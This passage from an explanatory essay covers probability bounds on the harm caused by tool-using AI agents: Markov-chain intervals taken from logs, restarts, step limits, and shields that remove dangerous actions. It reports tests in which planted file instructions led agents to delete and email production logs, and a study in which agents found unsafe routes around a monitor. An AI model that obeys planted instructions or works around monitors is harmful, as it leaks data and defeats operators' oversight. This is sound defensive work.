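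We can prove the important half of this with a supermartingale. Under every permitted row, the expected next value of the score u is at most its present value, so u is a supermartingale even if the choice of row depends on the agent's history. The 13.1% bound therefore holds for an agent with any kind of memory, as long as its probabilities always stay within the intervals.

Over a fixed number of steps, the two readings can give different answers. Suppose an agent's behaviour at each step can lie anywhere between cautious and hasty. A cautious step causes harm 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the run going. A hasty step causes harm 30% of the time and otherwise ends the run safely. Within two steps, the worst case is a cautious step followed by a hasty one, with a risk of 37%. If the mixture of the two is the same at both steps, the risk is at most 31%. An operator with a step limit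 should therefore use the step-by-step version unless they have good reason to think the probabilities are constant.

The step-by-step version is a Markov decision process, a chain in which at each step someone chooses an action that sets the probabilities of the next state. Here, an imaginary adversary chooses a row of transition probabilities within the intervals, trying to make the run end in harm.

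The adversary may choose combinations that no real agent would show. If errors are easy to repair on the tasks that cause the most errors, the highest error rate never occurs together with the lowest repair rate. The bound is still valid, but higher than it needs to be. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) shows that the problem generally can't be solved one state at a time when rows of the transition matrix are linked.

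If the intervals for transition probabilities reach down to zero, the upper bound on the chance of harm can be useless. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak, 2026) gives an example in which a state leads to the target with probability 1/n and to another ending with probability 1/n^2. The chance of reaching the target is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, even though both moves become rarer. If the target is harm and the intervals allow every n, the upper bound is 100%. To get a useful bound, an operator needs evidence that runs end safely at some minimum rate.

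### Getting the intervals from logs

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, calculate how far the true row for a state could be from the observed one. With confidence 1 - δ for all R uncertain rows at once, the absolute differences between the true and observed probabilities in a row add up to at most

√((2/n) × ln((2^k - 2)R/δ))

where k is the number of possible next states and n is the number of visits used. The analyst has to fix n before looking at the logs.

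For the 200 logged runs of the customer-service agent, the formula allows a total difference of up to 0.11 for Error and 0.038 for Normal at 95% confidence. The worst permitted table raises the chance of harm from Error from 1% to 6.6% and lowers the chance of finishing from Normal almost to zero, so the bound on the eventual risk is 94%. With 100 times as many runs and the same observed frequencies, the bound would be 8.7%. The formula is looser than necessary for rare outcomes because it allows the same total error however unlikely an outcome is.

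If the agent's next step depends on its history as well as its current state, the probabilities estimated from the logs are only averages over the histories that occurred, and the probabilities for a particular history can lie outside the interval. Baheri and Wei therefore add an allowance, η, for the largest total difference between the next-step probabilities of two histories that end in the same state. Over T steps, this raises the bound by at most Tη/2.

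That allowance can make the bound useless. If the agent's error rate rises from 4% to 8% after a repair, η is 0.08, because one outcome's probability rises by four percentage points and another's falls by four. Over 50 steps, the allowance reaches 200 percentage points. But if the operator knows that only the error rate depends on history, they can give that one move an interval of 4% to 8% and keep the rest of the table exact, which gives a bound of 8%.

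An operator can't measure η reliably. Baheri and Wei estimate it by comparing steps with different previous states, and they warn that this misses any dependence on older history. When they also took the previous action into account, they had too little data to test any row of one environment.

### Restarts and step limits

An operator can also change the system to make a bound's condition easier to check. If every run starts from the same restored state and stops after at most L steps, the operator can measure the risk p of a complete run directly. The probability that at least one of k runs fails is then at most kp, even if the runs tend to fail together. The bound needs no assumption about what happens within a run.

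Restarts are most useful when the hazard rises with time. For the agent whose hazard at step t was 0.00001 × t, a single run of 1,000 steps had a risk of over 99%. Dividing the work into 20 runs of 50 steps reduces this to 23%. Extrapolating from a 50-step test also gave 23%, which was far too low for one long run but is correct with restarts.

Restarts can also raise the risk if the early steps are the most dangerous, for instance because the agent doesn't yet know its surroundings. Suppose the hazard is 1% at the first step and 0.01% afterwards. One run of 1,000 steps has a risk of 10%, while 20 runs of 50 steps have a total risk of 26%.

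An engineer can compare the agent's context, memory and files with a saved copy to check whether a restart has reset them. But a restart can't recall a sent email or undo what customers have done since. The measured p also applies only while the model, tasks and outside services remain similar to those in the tests.

Software outside the model can enforce a limit of N steps per run, so the limit is easy to verify. The bound Ne still requires a value for e. Limiting the actions that can do harm is often better than limiting all steps. Suppose the software lets the customer-service agent send at most three messages per run, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm, whatever came before. The risk from messages is then at most 0.3%, even if the agent reads records for thousands of steps.

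The 0.1% could come from a person who reviews each message, but reviewers are also more likely to miss some errors than others. Testing them on random messages would again give only an average. A limit leaves work unfinished, and it doesn't cover scheduled jobs that continue after the run stops.

### Removing the actions that lead to harm

If no permitted sequence of actions can lead to harm, e is zero and the risk is zero over any number of steps. Engineers can check this condition by inspecting permissions and tools, without predicting what the model will do.

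Baheri and Wei extend this to environments that respond unpredictably. Their software, called a shield, lists the permitted actions for each combination of yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has write access. The bound assumes that the agent always chooses the most dangerous permitted action and that the environment responds in the worst way consistent with the logs. If the bound is too high, the shield removes actions one at a time until the bound is low enough. The agent can always stop and hand over to a person.

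They tested the shield in a simulated file system, using 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A chain fitted in the ordinary way estimated zero risk and removed nothing, and a hostile agent then caused harm every time. The shield instead assumed that an action the logs didn't cover could have any outcome on the engineers' list. It removed only 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the hostile agent then caused no harm.

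Baheri and Wei also tested seven controllers, the scripted agent and three small language models at two settings each, with 150 runs per controller. In some runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Up to 84.7% of a controller's runs were unsafe without the shield, but none of the 1,050 runs with it were. One model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because after an action was blocked, the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped.

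The guarantee doesn't depend on which model is in use, so the operator can replace the model without recalculating the bound. The Markov assumption now applies only to how the environment responds to an action. That is easier to check, because engineers can repeat the same call and see whether the response depends on anything they left out of the state. When Baheri and Wei removed the record of whether the agent had confirmation, their test rejected the Markov assumption in four of seven rows.

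Engineers still have to judge whether several conditions hold. Their list of each action's possible outcomes has to be complete, because one missing outcome breaks the guarantee. Stopping has to be safe, which it may not be if the agent has deleted customers' old records but not yet written the new ones. The restrictions also have to work as intended. In the security tests that Anthropic examined, the isolation meant to protect outside systems was missing, so a bound based on it would have been false. Engineers can test such a restriction directly, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

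Blocking most unsafe actions doesn't give a comparable bound. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Removing every dangerous action may also make the agent useless. A customer-service agent that can't send messages can't leak data by email, but it also can't answer customers. The operator could instead let it write only to the address in the customer's record. This prevents the agent from typing a wrong address, but if it can also edit the record, it can still send private data to a stranger in two permitted steps.
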